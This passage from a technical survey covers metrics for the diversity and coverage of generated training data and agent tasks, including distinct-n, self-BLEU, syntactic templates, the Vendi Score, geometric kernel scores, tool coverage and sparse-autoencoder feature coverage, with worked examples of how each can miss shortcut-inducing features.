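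Length distorted most of the scores. A long text has to reuse common phrases such as "of the", so its distinct-n falls and its compression ratio rises even if the writer is no more repetitive. In one collection, the original articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the human-written summaries averaged 52 words and had a ratio of 2.28. GPT-4's summaries had a ratio of 2.36, so they looked more varied than the original articles. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest summary of the same article lowered the articles' ratio to 2.27. All six models then looked more repetitive than the human writers, with ratios from 2.29 to 2.96.

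Rankings of training data can change in the same way. Among five sets of instructions for language models, Dolly looked the most varied at full length and Open Assistant came third. The two swapped places when length was controlled. Unnatural Instructions, which a model wrote with almost no human labour, was the most repetitive both times.

Cutting texts short hides any repetition near the end, where a generator often puts its stock instructions about the output. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, instead drew 40,000 n-grams at random from each set and computed the score on those. This also helps when one set has more tasks than another. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports a different correction, which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected if words were drawn at random from the vocabulary. For bigrams this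 changes very little. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion bigrams, so random text would hardly ever repeat one, and the expected number is almost the same as the total number of bigrams in the text.

Many of the scores were redundant. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with the scores that count distinct words and n-grams, so there is little reason to report those too. It correlated only moderately with self-repetition and weakly with self-BLEU. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* therefore recommends four scores: the compression ratio, the same ratio computed on parts of speech, self-repetition and self-BLEU. Average length should be reported with them, since scores for texts of different lengths aren't comparable.

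This comparison shows which scores provide separate information, but the team did not check any of them against human judgments of diversity. Self-BLEU in particular needs careful interpretation. It was below 0.05 for all six models, and only 0.002 for StableLM, whose summaries had the highest compression ratio of the six. *Loyal Agents* cites its self-BLEU of 0.02 or less and its distinct-2 above 0.22 as confirmation that its rewording step removed template-like repetition. A self-BLEU that low does show that long exact overlaps are rare, but sets that are repetitive in other ways can score just as low.

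Self-BLEU is also slow because it compares every text with every other. The team left out self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores after estimating that they would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. Compression is faster because it needs only one pass through the file.

### The same sentence in different words

Two instructions can have nearly the same structure without sharing many words:

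- Find the cheapest slate in the database
- Check the oldest loan in the archive

Distinct-2 is the number of different bigrams in a set of texts divided by the total number of bigrams. The tasks "Name the largest city in the country" and "Find the longest word in the sentence" have 12 bigrams in total. Only one, "in the", occurs in both tasks, so distinct-2 is 11/12, or 0.92. The score is high even though both tasks follow the same pattern of verb, article, superlative, noun, preposition, article, noun.

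*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding such patterns. A program labels each word with its part of speech, lists all runs of four to eight labels, and keeps the 100 most frequent as templates. One template matches both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share only the word "a". The template rate is the share of texts that contain at least one template.

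Templates six labels long appeared in 95% of film-review summaries written by language models and 38% of human-written texts. Some of that gap comes from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The human summaries had 0.040 templates per word and the models' summaries had between 0.041 and 0.151, with three of the nine models close to the human level. The rate also depends on the subject, as medical reviews follow a set form and 83% of the human-written ones contained a template.

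Making a model's output more random did not help. With the standard settings for this, about 97% of one model's film summaries still contained a template. When the same model followed prompts from Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, stories and blog posts, 99.1% of its texts contained one. About three quarters of the model's templates were also among the common patterns in its pre-training data, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences. So the tendency to use templates is probably present before anyone writes a prompt for generating tasks.

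Repeated syntax is usually harmless to an agent, but it can be a sign of a harmful pattern in the tasks. If every instruction asks for a superlative, such as the largest or newest item, an agent could learn to sort the table and take the top row whatever the user asked for. A list of the most frequent templates would show the superlative in every task, which might prompt a reviewer to look for what the tasks have in common. This works only when the shared feature appears in the grammar.

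### Why invalid tasks should not count

Random words score very well on distinct-n. As Guo and colleagues point out, even an untrained model can produce text with high lexical diversity, so comparing scores is meaningful only among texts that meet some basic standard of quality.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested how much this matters. They used programs because a computer can check both their validity and their meaning. They wrote 108 open-ended prompts, each describing an input and asking for any function that processes it, and each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all of those inputs. The score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different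 meanings among the valid programs divided by the number of programs written. If 20 of 32 programs are valid and have 12 different meanings among them, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

The team compared models trained only to imitate example answers with models that had also gone through preference tuning, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. The preference-tuned models scored 0.83 standard deviations lower on lexical variety and 1.30 lower on variety of program structure, but 0.77 higher on effective semantic diversity. Someone who used word overlap to choose a generator would therefore have picked a model with less semantic diversity.

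The preference-tuned models did better because more of their programs ran. Among valid programs alone, they repeated the same meaning more often than the other models, by 1.31 standard deviations. The difference in lexical variety almost disappeared in that comparison, which suggests that much of the other models' extra variety came from programs that did not work.

A score based on meaning can still mislead if invalid items stay in the set. Shypula and colleagues also used a pairwise version, which gives the share of pairs that differ and counts a valid program as different from an invalid one. They needed it to compare groups of valid programs of different sizes, and the rule has no effect when every program is valid. In an unfiltered set, however, invalid programs can raise the score. With 16 identical valid programs and 16 invalid ones, 256 of the 496 pairs would count as different, for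 a score of 0.52. If all 32 programs were valid and identical, the score would be 0.

The same reasoning applies to agent tasks. An impossible task teaches the agent nothing, and one with a faulty reward check may teach it something the designer didn't intend. Neither adds useful variety, but a garbled instruction can easily raise the score by containing n-grams that occur nowhere else.

How much filtering matters depends on the generator. Greenstein and colleagues found that roughly 20% to 50% of the raw output at some stages of their pipeline was unusable until they tightened the filters. But with Nguyen and colleagues' brainstorming method, excluding unusable output removed only about one of 13 distinct exercises.

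### The newest invoice and the stock phrase

Sets A and B of INVOICE have the same 1,000 instructions, so any score computed from the instructions alone is identical for both. Including the text of the invoices makes very little difference. Suppose each folder holds 20 invoices of 100 words, or 2 million words in all, and the generator made set B by swapping two dates in each of 200 folders. Each swap changes at most four bigrams, the ones just before and just after each date. At most 800 of about 2 million bigrams differ, so distinct-2 changes by no more than 0.0004. That is well within the noise, since distinct-1 typically varied by 0.001 or more when Greenstein and colleagues recomputed it on random subsamples of their data.

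A better word count would not solve this, because both sets contain the same dates, and "take the newest" depends on how one date compares with the others in its folder.

A stock phrase is much easier to detect. Suppose the generator ends all 1,000 instructions with "Save your answer to result.txt when you are done." The sentence contains six 4-grams, and each occurs in 999 other instructions, so every instruction has a self-repetition score of at least log(1 + 6 × 999), or 8.7 with natural logarithms. An instruction that shares no 4-gram with any other scores 0. The repeated sentence also raises the compression ratio.

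Anyone who read three of these tasks would notice the phrase. Counting is more useful when a phrase occurs in 2% of tasks, or when 20 tasks are almost word-for-word copies of one another, because a reviewer reading a small sample could easily miss them. Word-overlap scores are good at finding copies, stock phrases and templates, and all but the pairwise scores take very little compute. A list of the most repeated phrases is more helpful than the score itself because it shows the reviewer what to look for.

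Such a list would also have shown the meaningless tag in Yang and colleagues' training questions, but not that it appeared only on factual questions. Finding that would have required counting the tag separately for each type of question.

Having a model reword a stock phrase improves every score in this section, but it doesn't change what the tasks require. If all 1,000 tasks still require the agent to save a file called result.txt, the agent can learn just as easily to save one whether or not the user wants it. Rewording also makes the shared requirement harder to find by searching for repeated words.

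## What does spread in embedding space measure?

"Book a room" and "Reserve us some meeting space" have no words in common, so a word-overlap metric scores them as completely different. Embeddings can correct this. A model called an encoder maps each task to a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and it should place two requests for the same booking close together whatever their wording. A diversity score then measures how far the points spread.

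The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. Cosine similarity is 0 when the two embeddings are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance between the two points.

### From distances to one number

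Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 scores of this kind in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* and found the terminology inconsistent. For example, one paper uses "Remote-Clique" for the sum of all distances, and another uses it for their mean. Knowing three types of score is enough to follow most of the argument.

**Mean pairwise distance** is the most common. For n tasks with distance dᵢⱼ between tasks i and j, it is

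2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

**The Vendi Score** comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of tasks, in which each task has a similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one direction in the embedding space. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

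VS = exp(− Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of different tasks in a set. It is 1 if all n tasks are identical and n if no two have anything in common. A set with 90 copies of one task and 10 copies of an unrelated one scores 1.38, because the rare second task adds little. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with a parameter q, where q = 1 gives the original.

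**Cluster-based scores** require sorting the points into k groups, usually with k-means, which places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest. Cluster inertia is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres. Partition entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of points in group i. It is highest when the groups are the same size.

Suppose an encoder gives a similarity of 0.9 to every pair of the three booking requests from the previous section, and 0.5 to every pair of the three instructions that begin "Use the app to". These similarities are invented, but a good encoder should produce values like them. The Vendi Score is then 1.34 for the booking requests and 2.38 for the app instructions. Distinct-2 and self-BLEU gave the opposite ranking, with the booking requests as the more diverse set.

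### Crossed and matched tasks

In TWO-BY-TWO, the crossed set has every combination of industry and tool, and the matched set has only two of them. In a hypothetical embedding with two equally weighted components, one for industry and one for tool, two tasks have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither.

In the crossed set, each task shares both features with a quarter of the set, one feature with half of it, and neither with the remaining quarter. The mean similarity is ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5. In the matched set, each task shares both features with half the set and neither with the other half, so the mean is also 0.5.

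The eigenvalues do differ. They are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for the crossed set, which gives a Vendi Score of 2.83, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the matched set, which gives 2. (The crossed set scores less than 4 because tasks that share one feature are half similar.)

| Score (constructed example) | Crossed set | Matched set |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean Euclidean distance | 0.85 | 0.71 |
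| Vendi Score | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Partition entropy, 2 groups | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Partition entropy, 4 groups | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Cluster inertia, 2 groups | 250 | 0 |
| Cluster inertia, 4 groups | 0 | 0 |

The means in the table include each task's pairing with itself, which makes almost no difference with 1,000 tasks.

Mean cosine similarity misses the pairing for a simple reason. If all embeddings have length 1, the mean similarity equals the squared length of the average embedding. The average embedding depends on how often each feature occurs, and not on which features occur together. In this example the mean similarity works out as

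½ Σ p(industry)² + ½ Σ p(tool)²

and no term contains the combination of an industry and a tool. Friedman and Dieng make the same point with coloured shapes: average similarity doesn't account for correlations between features, and their score does. Mean Euclidean distance also separates the two sets, because taking a square root stops the features from simply adding up. The cluster-based scores separate them or not depending on the number of groups, and the two scores need different numbers.

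The Vendi Score can therefore fall when features are confounded, but the drop from 2.83 to 2 is large only because the embedding has two components. Suppose it instead had 100 equally weighted two-way features, of which 98 vary independently and the other two are industry and tool. In a very large set, the Vendi Score would be 20.0 with industry and tool crossed and 19.9 with them matched. Matching them would barely change the score, but an agent could still take the same shortcut as before.

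A developer also has only one of the two scores, and can't tell from 19.9 alone that 20.0 was possible, let alone that the 0.1 difference comes from tools being correlated with industries.

### A feature that every task shares

Suppose that all the tasks share a feature, such as an instruction to save the answer to a particular file, and that this adds the same vector v to every embedding. Euclidean distances don't change, because (a + v) − (b + v) = a − b, so a score based on them doesn't change either.

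Adding a component with the same value to every embedding changes the cosine distance between tasks but not the Euclidean distance. Suppose two tasks have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Adding a third component equal to 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the cosine distance falls to 0.5, while the Euclidean distance stays at 1.41. However, many encoders rescale every embedding to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance, so the shared component changes both.

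That is a weak point in favour of cosine distance. Two texts could have a low distance because they share a subject or format, or because of the encoder, since embeddings of unrelated texts often point in similar directions. As in the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind, a mean similarity of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a matched baseline.

### Copies in the corners

A more basic problem is that mean pairwise distance can be higher for a set with many duplicates than for a set of distinct points. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) illustrates this with 16 points in a square. The mean distance is 0.71 if the points form an even grid and 0.91, the highest possible value, if four points are placed on each corner. A generator could therefore score higher with four copies each of four extreme tasks than with 16 different tasks.

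Average dissimilarity can miss duplicates in practice. When Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, one program's output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. That program ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but was the least diverse by the Vendi Score.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms for a good score on a set of fixed size:

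- **Monotonicity.** If some distances grow and none shrink, the score must rise.
- **Uniqueness.** Replacing a copy of another item with something new must raise the score.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the distances must not make the score jump.

None of the 14 existing scores the paper examines satisfies all three axioms. Mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness, as the corners example shows. The Vendi Score fails both monotonicity and uniqueness. In one example with three points on a circle, moving the third point further from the other two lowers their Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916. Counting distinct items satisfies uniqueness but fails the other two axioms, since moving a copy slightly makes it count as new.

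They also constructed two scores that satisfy all three axioms. Both are NP-hard to compute, so they are impractical for large sets, though they might be usable for about a hundred items.

### A volume for each task

Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, offer a partial solution. They place a mound of volume 1 over each point, highest at the point itself and falling away on all sides. The score is the volume that the mounds cover together, counting any overlap once:

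D = ∫ φ(distance from z to the nearest task) dz

where φ is the height of a mound at a given distance from its centre. Two copies of a task have the same mound, so they count as one. Two tasks at distance r score

1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the width of the mounds. The score is 1 for copies, 1.71 when r is twice σ, and close to 2 when the tasks are far apart. Someone has to choose σ, and with very narrow mounds every task counts as fully new.

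This score satisfies all three axioms for points in Euclidean space, which includes embeddings. Ban and colleagues give fast exact methods for up to three dimensions. For the hundreds of dimensions in a real embedding, they give a randomised method that can approximate the true value to any desired accuracy. By their formula, scoring a set of 1,000 tasks with an error below 1% at 95% confidence would take about 300 million distance checks, which is easily feasible. The approximation varies slightly from run to run, so the axioms hold strictly only for the exact value. It is still unknown whether any practical score satisfies the axioms for arbitrary distances, including ones that no set of points could produce.

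They also found that the older scores can fail on ordinary distances. For example, a set might contain two copies each of two items. Altering one copy so that it moves slightly towards the other item gives the set three distinct items instead of two, but lowers both the mean distance and the Vendi Score.

It's less clear that these axioms are right for training data. Mironov and Prokhorenkova, who use diversity and coverage interchangeably, prove that under uniqueness and continuity the score cannot depend on which items have copies. A set with 999 copies of one task and one copy of another must therefore score the same as a set with 500 copies of each, even though training on the two sets would be very different.

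TWO-BY-TWO shows the drawback. If we change two of the 1,000 matched tasks so that one library task needs email and one clinic task needs the database, all four combinations occur, and the geometric score jumps to exactly its value for the fully crossed set. But the distinguishing share α for the shortcut from industry to tool is only 0.2%, compared with 50% in the crossed set. The Vendi Score breaks two of the axioms, but it rises only from 2.00 to 2.01, which makes it the better guide here to whether a shortcut will survive training.

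### Tests on sets of known diversity

Su and colleagues tested diversity scores empirically. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each component, they built sequences of five sets of 10,000 items in which only that component increased, then checked whether each score put the five sets in the right order. They did this with artificial points and with Wikipedia sentences, which they categorized by article topic.

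Six scores ordered the sets of artificial points almost perfectly on all three components, but none did so on real sentences. The average rank correlation with the correct order there was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which builds a network over the embeddings, 0.85 for cluster inertia and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. For mean pairwise distance, the correlation was about half what it had been on the artificial points. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all and recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi Score.

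Some of the errors may come from the test itself, because about 18% of the sampled sentences had little to do with their topic. The benchmark also consists of single sentences, whereas an agent task may include a long instruction, a database and thousands of lines of code. The benchmark sorts every item into one system of categories, so it doesn't test for two features that vary together. If the categories are industries, the crossed and matched sets are equal in variety, balance and disparity.

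A second group of scores compares the generated set with a reference set of real data. They come in pairs, with a fidelity score that measures how realistic the generated items are and a diversity score that measures how much of the real data's range they reach, which is closer to coverage. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected known ways such scores fail and turned them into simple sanity checks on artificial data. In one check, nine of ten clusters disappear from the generated set.

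All six pairs of scores failed many of the checks. The most relevant check uses two sets that differ greatly in one dimension and are identical in many others, and none of the 12 scores responded to it as it should. Räisä and colleagues think the identical dimensions drown out the difference in a Euclidean distance, much as the 98 other features drowned out the match between industry and tool. An incidental feature in a set of tasks is likely to be this kind of difference.

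Räisä and colleagues defend testing on these artificial sets, which may look nothing like real data. They argue that a score which fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, and that real data probably contains several of the problems at once. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful, but they warn practitioners that all current scores are bad at finding a difference in one dimension among many.

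### 1,000 environments

Developers of generated environments still use these scores. Wang, Xu and colleagues used their *Agent World Model* pipeline to produce 1,000 environments with 10 tasks each. They embedded each environment's scenario description together with the structure of its database and tools. As the pool grew, the diversity of the embeddings stayed stable and the number of topics rose steadily. They take the stable diversity as a sign that new environments kept adding new content.

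That inference is unreliable if the score is a mean pairwise distance, which the team reports elsewhere in the paper. A generator that picks at random from only 50 unrelated ideas would have a mean distance of about 0.98 for both 100 and 1,000 environments, although at least 950 of the 1,000 would be repeats. The mean stays stable whenever the generator keeps drawing from the same distribution, however narrow.

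Other evidence in the paper is stronger and rules out copies. The team rejected any new scenario whose similarity to an existing one exceeded 0.85 and capped the number of scenarios in common categories. It also compared the code directly and found that no function appeared in more than one environment and that tool names hardly overlapped.

They also compared three generators on 100 environments each. The mean distance was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude 4.5 and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. They conclude that the diversity comes from the pipeline's design rather than the model. That may be right, but generators with similar averages could each still favor certain kinds of environments, and not necessarily the same kinds. Qwen3.5 had the highest mean distance, and all of its environments contained bugs. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can get a high Vendi Score, as it can on distinct-n.

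The 1,000 environments also share features by design. In every task the user has already logged in, the tools can do what the user asks, and the agent should never refuse. The check on the format of tool calls also penalises refusals. After training, the 8-billion-parameter agent did much better on a tool-use benchmark overall, but its score on the hallucination section, where calling no tool can be the right answer, fell from 76.4 to 70.8. The 4-billion and 14-billion agents' scores on that section hardly changed. The team attributes the weakness to the format check, so the lack of tasks that call for refusal may have contributed only a little. An embedding of scenarios, databases and tools doesn't capture the fact that refusing is never right in these tasks.

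### 50 programming exercises

Nguyen and colleagues compared the Vendi Score with human judgment. The Vendi Score, computed on embeddings, gave about 8 distinct usable Python exercises, or 12 with brainstorming. Three experts in programming education also sorted exercises into groups of similar ones. Out of 50 exercises, the experts found about 9 distinct usable ones for a prompt that asked the model to think step by step and about 16 for the brainstorming prompt.

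The method that the experts judged more diverse also has the higher Vendi Score, but the experts saw a larger difference. The score is expected to be lower than the experts' count, because a person who puts two cooking exercises in separate groups counts them as two, while the Vendi Score counts them as fewer than two if their embeddings are similar.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. All three experts worked on the same programming concept, but each had a different theme, so nobody could check whether they would have agreed. They were also looking for differences between exercises, and an expert who sorts exercises by meaning would have no particular reason to notice a feature they all share, such as every correct answer being a positive number.

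### A correlation of 0.973

Better evidence of practical value would be a score that predicts how well a model does after training. Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, report a striking result of this kind. Their scores compare a generated set G with a reference set H, and build on the earth mover's distance W between them (also called the Wasserstein distance), averaged over the points. Let N be the average distance from a point in G to its nearest point in H, and κ the mean distance between points in H. Then

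fidelity = exp(−N / κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N) / κ)

Suppose the reference has two equally common topics and the generated set has only one of them. Every generated point has a match in the reference, so N is 0 and fidelity is 1. But half the generated points would have to move to the other topic to match the reference, so W is half the distance between the topics. κ has the same value, so diversity is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

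The team built seven training sets of nearly equal size by having a model write variations on between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They then trained a small language model on each set and tested it on held-out problems. Accuracy correlated with the diversity score at r = 0.973. Its correlation with fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant.

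The seven sets were designed to differ only in the number of original problems behind them. Accuracy and the diversity score both rose with that number. Any other score that rose with it would also have correlated strongly with accuracy. The result shows that the diversity score can detect this kind of narrowness in mathematics problems, even though three standard clustering methods found no usable groups in the same embeddings. Their failure is a reason for caution about using cluster-based scores on generated tasks. The result doesn't show that the diversity score could rank sets from different generators, or sets that differ in several ways at once.

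The choice of reference matters even more for incidental features. The team had the generator write one variation on every GSM8K problem and used those as the reference, because the generator's style would have affected a comparison with the original problems. This was sensible for measuring differences in structure between problems, but any habit of the generator is present in both G and H and mostly cancels out. A developer who wants to find such habits would need a reference from another source, ideally real tasks.

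### What the encoder leaves out

Every score in this section is computed from embeddings, so its value depends on what the encoder represents. When Su and colleagues replaced their encoder with one trained to recognise writing style, the scores no longer measured diversity of meaning. Results also differed among encoders built to represent meaning. Mean pairwise distance measured both variety and balance poorly with one encoder and reasonably well with another, while with a third it measured balance well but variety poorly.

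As with word overlap, no score computed from the instructions alone can separate sets A and B of INVOICE. Adding the text of the folders would change the embeddings of the 200 tasks with swapped dates. But to capture whether the right invoice is the newest, the encoder would have to identify the invoice that fits the description and compare its date with all the others in the folder. Encoders are trained to place texts on similar subjects close together, which doesn't require that comparison. If the embeddings don't capture whether the right invoice is the newest, no score computed from them can separate the sets on that basis.

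An encoder that represented this would still help very little. Suppose "newest or older" is one of 100 equally weighted features. Two random tasks from set A would always match on it, and two from set B would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The sets' mean similarities would therefore differ by 0.32 / 100, or 0.0032. This is about a third of the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 in the comparison of generators, which was already too small to matter.

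The Vendi Score doesn't require an encoder, because it accepts any valid similarity function. A developer could set the similarity of two tasks to 1 if the right invoice is the newest in both or an older one in both, and to 0 otherwise. Set A would then score 1, the lowest possible value, and set B would score 1.65. But only a developer who already suspected a problem with the dates would think to use that function.

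## How is coverage of tools, worlds and skills counted?

Coverage is the share of items on a stated list, such as tools, industries or skills, that the tasks reach. It measures each feature separately, whereas an embedding mixes all the features of a task together. Knowing which items are missing is often more useful than knowing the percentage. If the tasks cover 90% of a list of 50 tools, the developer can print the names of the five missing tools and have the generator write tasks for them.

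The definition of coverage does not specify who writes the list, how finely the list is divided, or whether one occurrence is enough to count an item as covered. Each of these choices can greatly change the score.

### 7.4% of the tasks, 53.5% of the worlds

Jeong and Yoon (2026) give unusually complete counts in *AGENTMERCURY*. Their generator, AgentMercury, starts from a short description of a business. It invents a company, chooses its software services, designs and fills the database, and writes rules the data should satisfy. For example, a rule may require an event in one service to have a matching record in another. The environment doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to follow them, and a program can check afterwards whether it did. The generator writes the tasks last, about ten per company.

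The resulting set has 43,300 tasks. One training run of 200 updates used 3,200 of them, taken from the set in random order.

| | Whole set | Used in training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43,300 | 3,200 | 7.4% |
| Environments | 4,326 | 2,313 | 53.5% |
| Industry descriptions | 2,287 | 1,438 | 62.9% |
| Tools | 842 | 638 | 75.8% |
| Types of database table | 222 | 137 | 61.7% |
| Combinations of services | 148 | 93 | 62.8% |

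The 3,200 tasks, which Jeong and Yoon describe as a broad cross-section of the generated worlds, cover about the share of environments that chance would produce. Each environment has ten tasks, and one is enough to cover it. A random 7.4% of tasks would miss all ten with probability (1 − 0.074)¹⁰, or 46%, so about 54% of environments should be covered. The result would be the same if the 4,326 environments were copies of one company under different names.

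The tool count is more informative. An average environment offers 16.1 tools, so an average tool appears in about 83 environments. A random sample of more than half the environments would almost always include such a tool, yet the training run left out 204 tools. Most of those 204 must therefore appear in only a few environments. The score counts a tool the same whether it appears in one environment or all of them.

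The trained agents improved. One with 4 billion parameters rose from 12.3 to 15.7 on a benchmark of business tasks and from 45.9 to 56.0 on a mathematics competition. But Jeong and Yoon did not train a comparison agent on fewer environments, so these gains don't show how much the breadth of the set contributed.

### Who writes the list, and how finely?

The list used in the table above is the generated set itself, so the whole set would score 100% in every row whatever it contained. The percentages measure how well the training run sampled the generator's output, not how well that output covers real business.

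The level of detail in the categories matters just as much. Jeong and Yoon report that their environments span 14 industries and 2,287 distinct industry descriptions. The training run covered 63% of the descriptions and almost certainly all 14 industries. Li, Jin and colleagues sort agent environments into eight domains, including games, coding and embodied agents. AgentMercury's thousands of companies would cover only one or two of those domains.

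Tool counts are ambiguous in the same way. Every environment has ten core tools for handling employee records, email and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each further type of record adds four more, to search, list, get and update it. The 842 tools are the ten core ones plus four for each of 208 types of record. An agent that has learned to search invoices may find it easy to search support tickets. If so, a list of operations would be more meaningful than a list of tools, and a single environment could cover all four operations. The scheme also has no tool for deleting records, and a developer who wants agents to practise that would not discover the gap by counting the existing tools.

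AgentMercury's tasks differ more clearly in their tools than in their wording. Jeong and Yoon first represented each task by its word frequencies, giving more weight to rarer words, and grouped the tasks into nine clusters. The clusters had nearly the same make-up, with customer-relationship software as the main domain for 53% to 61% of the tasks in each. When they represented the same tasks by the available tools, the tasks formed separate groups for customer relations, billing, project management and support. Some of this separation is inevitable because billing tasks come with billing tools, but it is still a reason to prefer counting tools over measuring distances between instructions in a set like this one.

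The wording of the tasks did show repetition that the tool count misses. The average similarity between two tasks was only 0.13, but the median similarity between a task and its nearest neighbour was 0.83, and 8.3% of tasks had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.99. If these near-copies came from writing ten tasks per environment, about 78% of the pairs would share an environment, but only 17% did. The generator was evidently reusing templates across companies, so an agent can get almost the same instruction in environments that count as different.

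### Listing both values of a feature

A list of tools doesn't show whether a tool is present in every environment. Every AgentMercury environment has Slack, so an agent could learn to expect it everywhere. But a tool list would mark Slack as covered whether it appeared in one environment or all 4,326.

Listing both values of each feature, here "has Slack" and "has no Slack", fixes this. AgentMercury then covers one of the two. In INVOICE, the two values would be "the right invoice is the newest" and "the right invoice is an older one". Set A covers only the first and scores 50%, while set B covers both. This separates the two sets much more clearly than any score based on words or embeddings did, but it depends on someone listing the feature.

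### Reading the list from a model's activations

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of skills from inside a language model. Writing such a list by hand is slow, and people forget some skills.

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The layer used here produces 4,096. A single one of these numbers rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each idea over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero:

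1. The encoder turns the 4,096 activations, x, into 65,536 numbers, z. It keeps the 20 largest and sets the rest to zero.
2. The decoder tries to rebuild x from those 20 numbers, giving x̂.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small.

Only 20 entries can describe each token, so each entry has to carry a lot of information. Many entries each respond to a single recognisable pattern, and researchers call these entries features. In this autoencoder, feature 2039 responds to questions about robbery and burglary, feature 17612 to requests for help with cheating on tests, and feature 46477 to the word "According".

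Feature Activation Coverage, or FAC, uses these features as its list:

1. For each feature, a language model reads the ten passages that activate it most strongly and summarises what they have in common.
2. The language model rates how relevant the feature is to the purpose of the training data, such as detecting toxic messages. The team drops features with a rating below "maybe".
3. A feature counts as present in a data set if at least one text activates it above a threshold.
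4. The score is the share of the relevant features present in a reference set that are also present in the generated set.

If the reference set activates 500 relevant features and the generated set activates 400 of them, FAC is 0.8. Each of the 100 missing features has a description, which a generator can use to write texts for that feature. The autoencoder then checks whether those texts activate the intended feature.

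Across data sets for toxicity detection, the FAC score correlated with the trained model's performance at r = 0.95, while distinct-1 had a correlation of −0.58 and mean cosine distance had only a weak correlation. For the other tasks, FAC's correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. In a test of instruction following, 2,000 texts written to fill gaps in coverage gave results comparable to those of Magpie, an earlier generated set of 300,000.

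Li, Wu and colleagues also varied coverage directly. When they filled 30% of the gaps for instruction following, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's in 10.2% of comparisons. Filling all the gaps raised this to 21.3%. Filling more gaps also added texts, but for toxicity detection, coverage still helped when the team held the total at 200 texts.

These experiments used single texts rather than agent tasks, and the team warns that features from one layer may not be enough for complex reasoning. Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. The same generated texts activated 81.8% of the missing toxicity features at a threshold of 0, but only 40.7% at 2.

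### The features that FAC discards

Choosing relevant features is a large part of why FAC works. On toxicity detection, a model trained without generated texts scored 39.0. The score rose to 50.6 with texts written for randomly chosen autoencoder features, and to 62.6 with texts written for missing relevant features. Human reviewers confirmed the relevance ratings of 84% to 86% of the features they checked and judged 4% to 6% irrelevant.

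However, this filter removes the evidence needed to find incidental features. The language model correctly rated "According" as irrelevant to toxicity. But if a generator started every toxic example with "According to my friend" and no harmless example that way, the detector could learn to flag the word, and FAC would stay the same. Keeping the feature on the list wouldn't help either, because its presence would only raise coverage.

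FAC could in principle reveal a constant feature if the reference set came from real use. Real folders sometimes require an older invoice and set A never does, so an older invoice being the right one could appear among the missing features. But the autoencoder probably wouldn't have a feature for this, because it depends on comparing dates across a folder. Even if it did, the relevance filter would have to keep it, and a language model would reasonably classify the invoice's description as relevant and its date as irrelevant.

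### Counting pairs

In TWO-BY-TWO, the crossed and matched sets each contain both values of every feature, so single-feature coverage is full for both and can't distinguish them. Their pair coverage differs, because the crossed set contains all four combinations of industry and tool, while the matched set contains two, or 50%.

Software testers use this kind of count because many faults appear only when particular settings occur together. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises fault studies reporting that testing all pairs of settings can find over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. In the researchers' own experiments, which used 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects, the share of combinations covered was a valid predictor of how well a set of tests detects faults.

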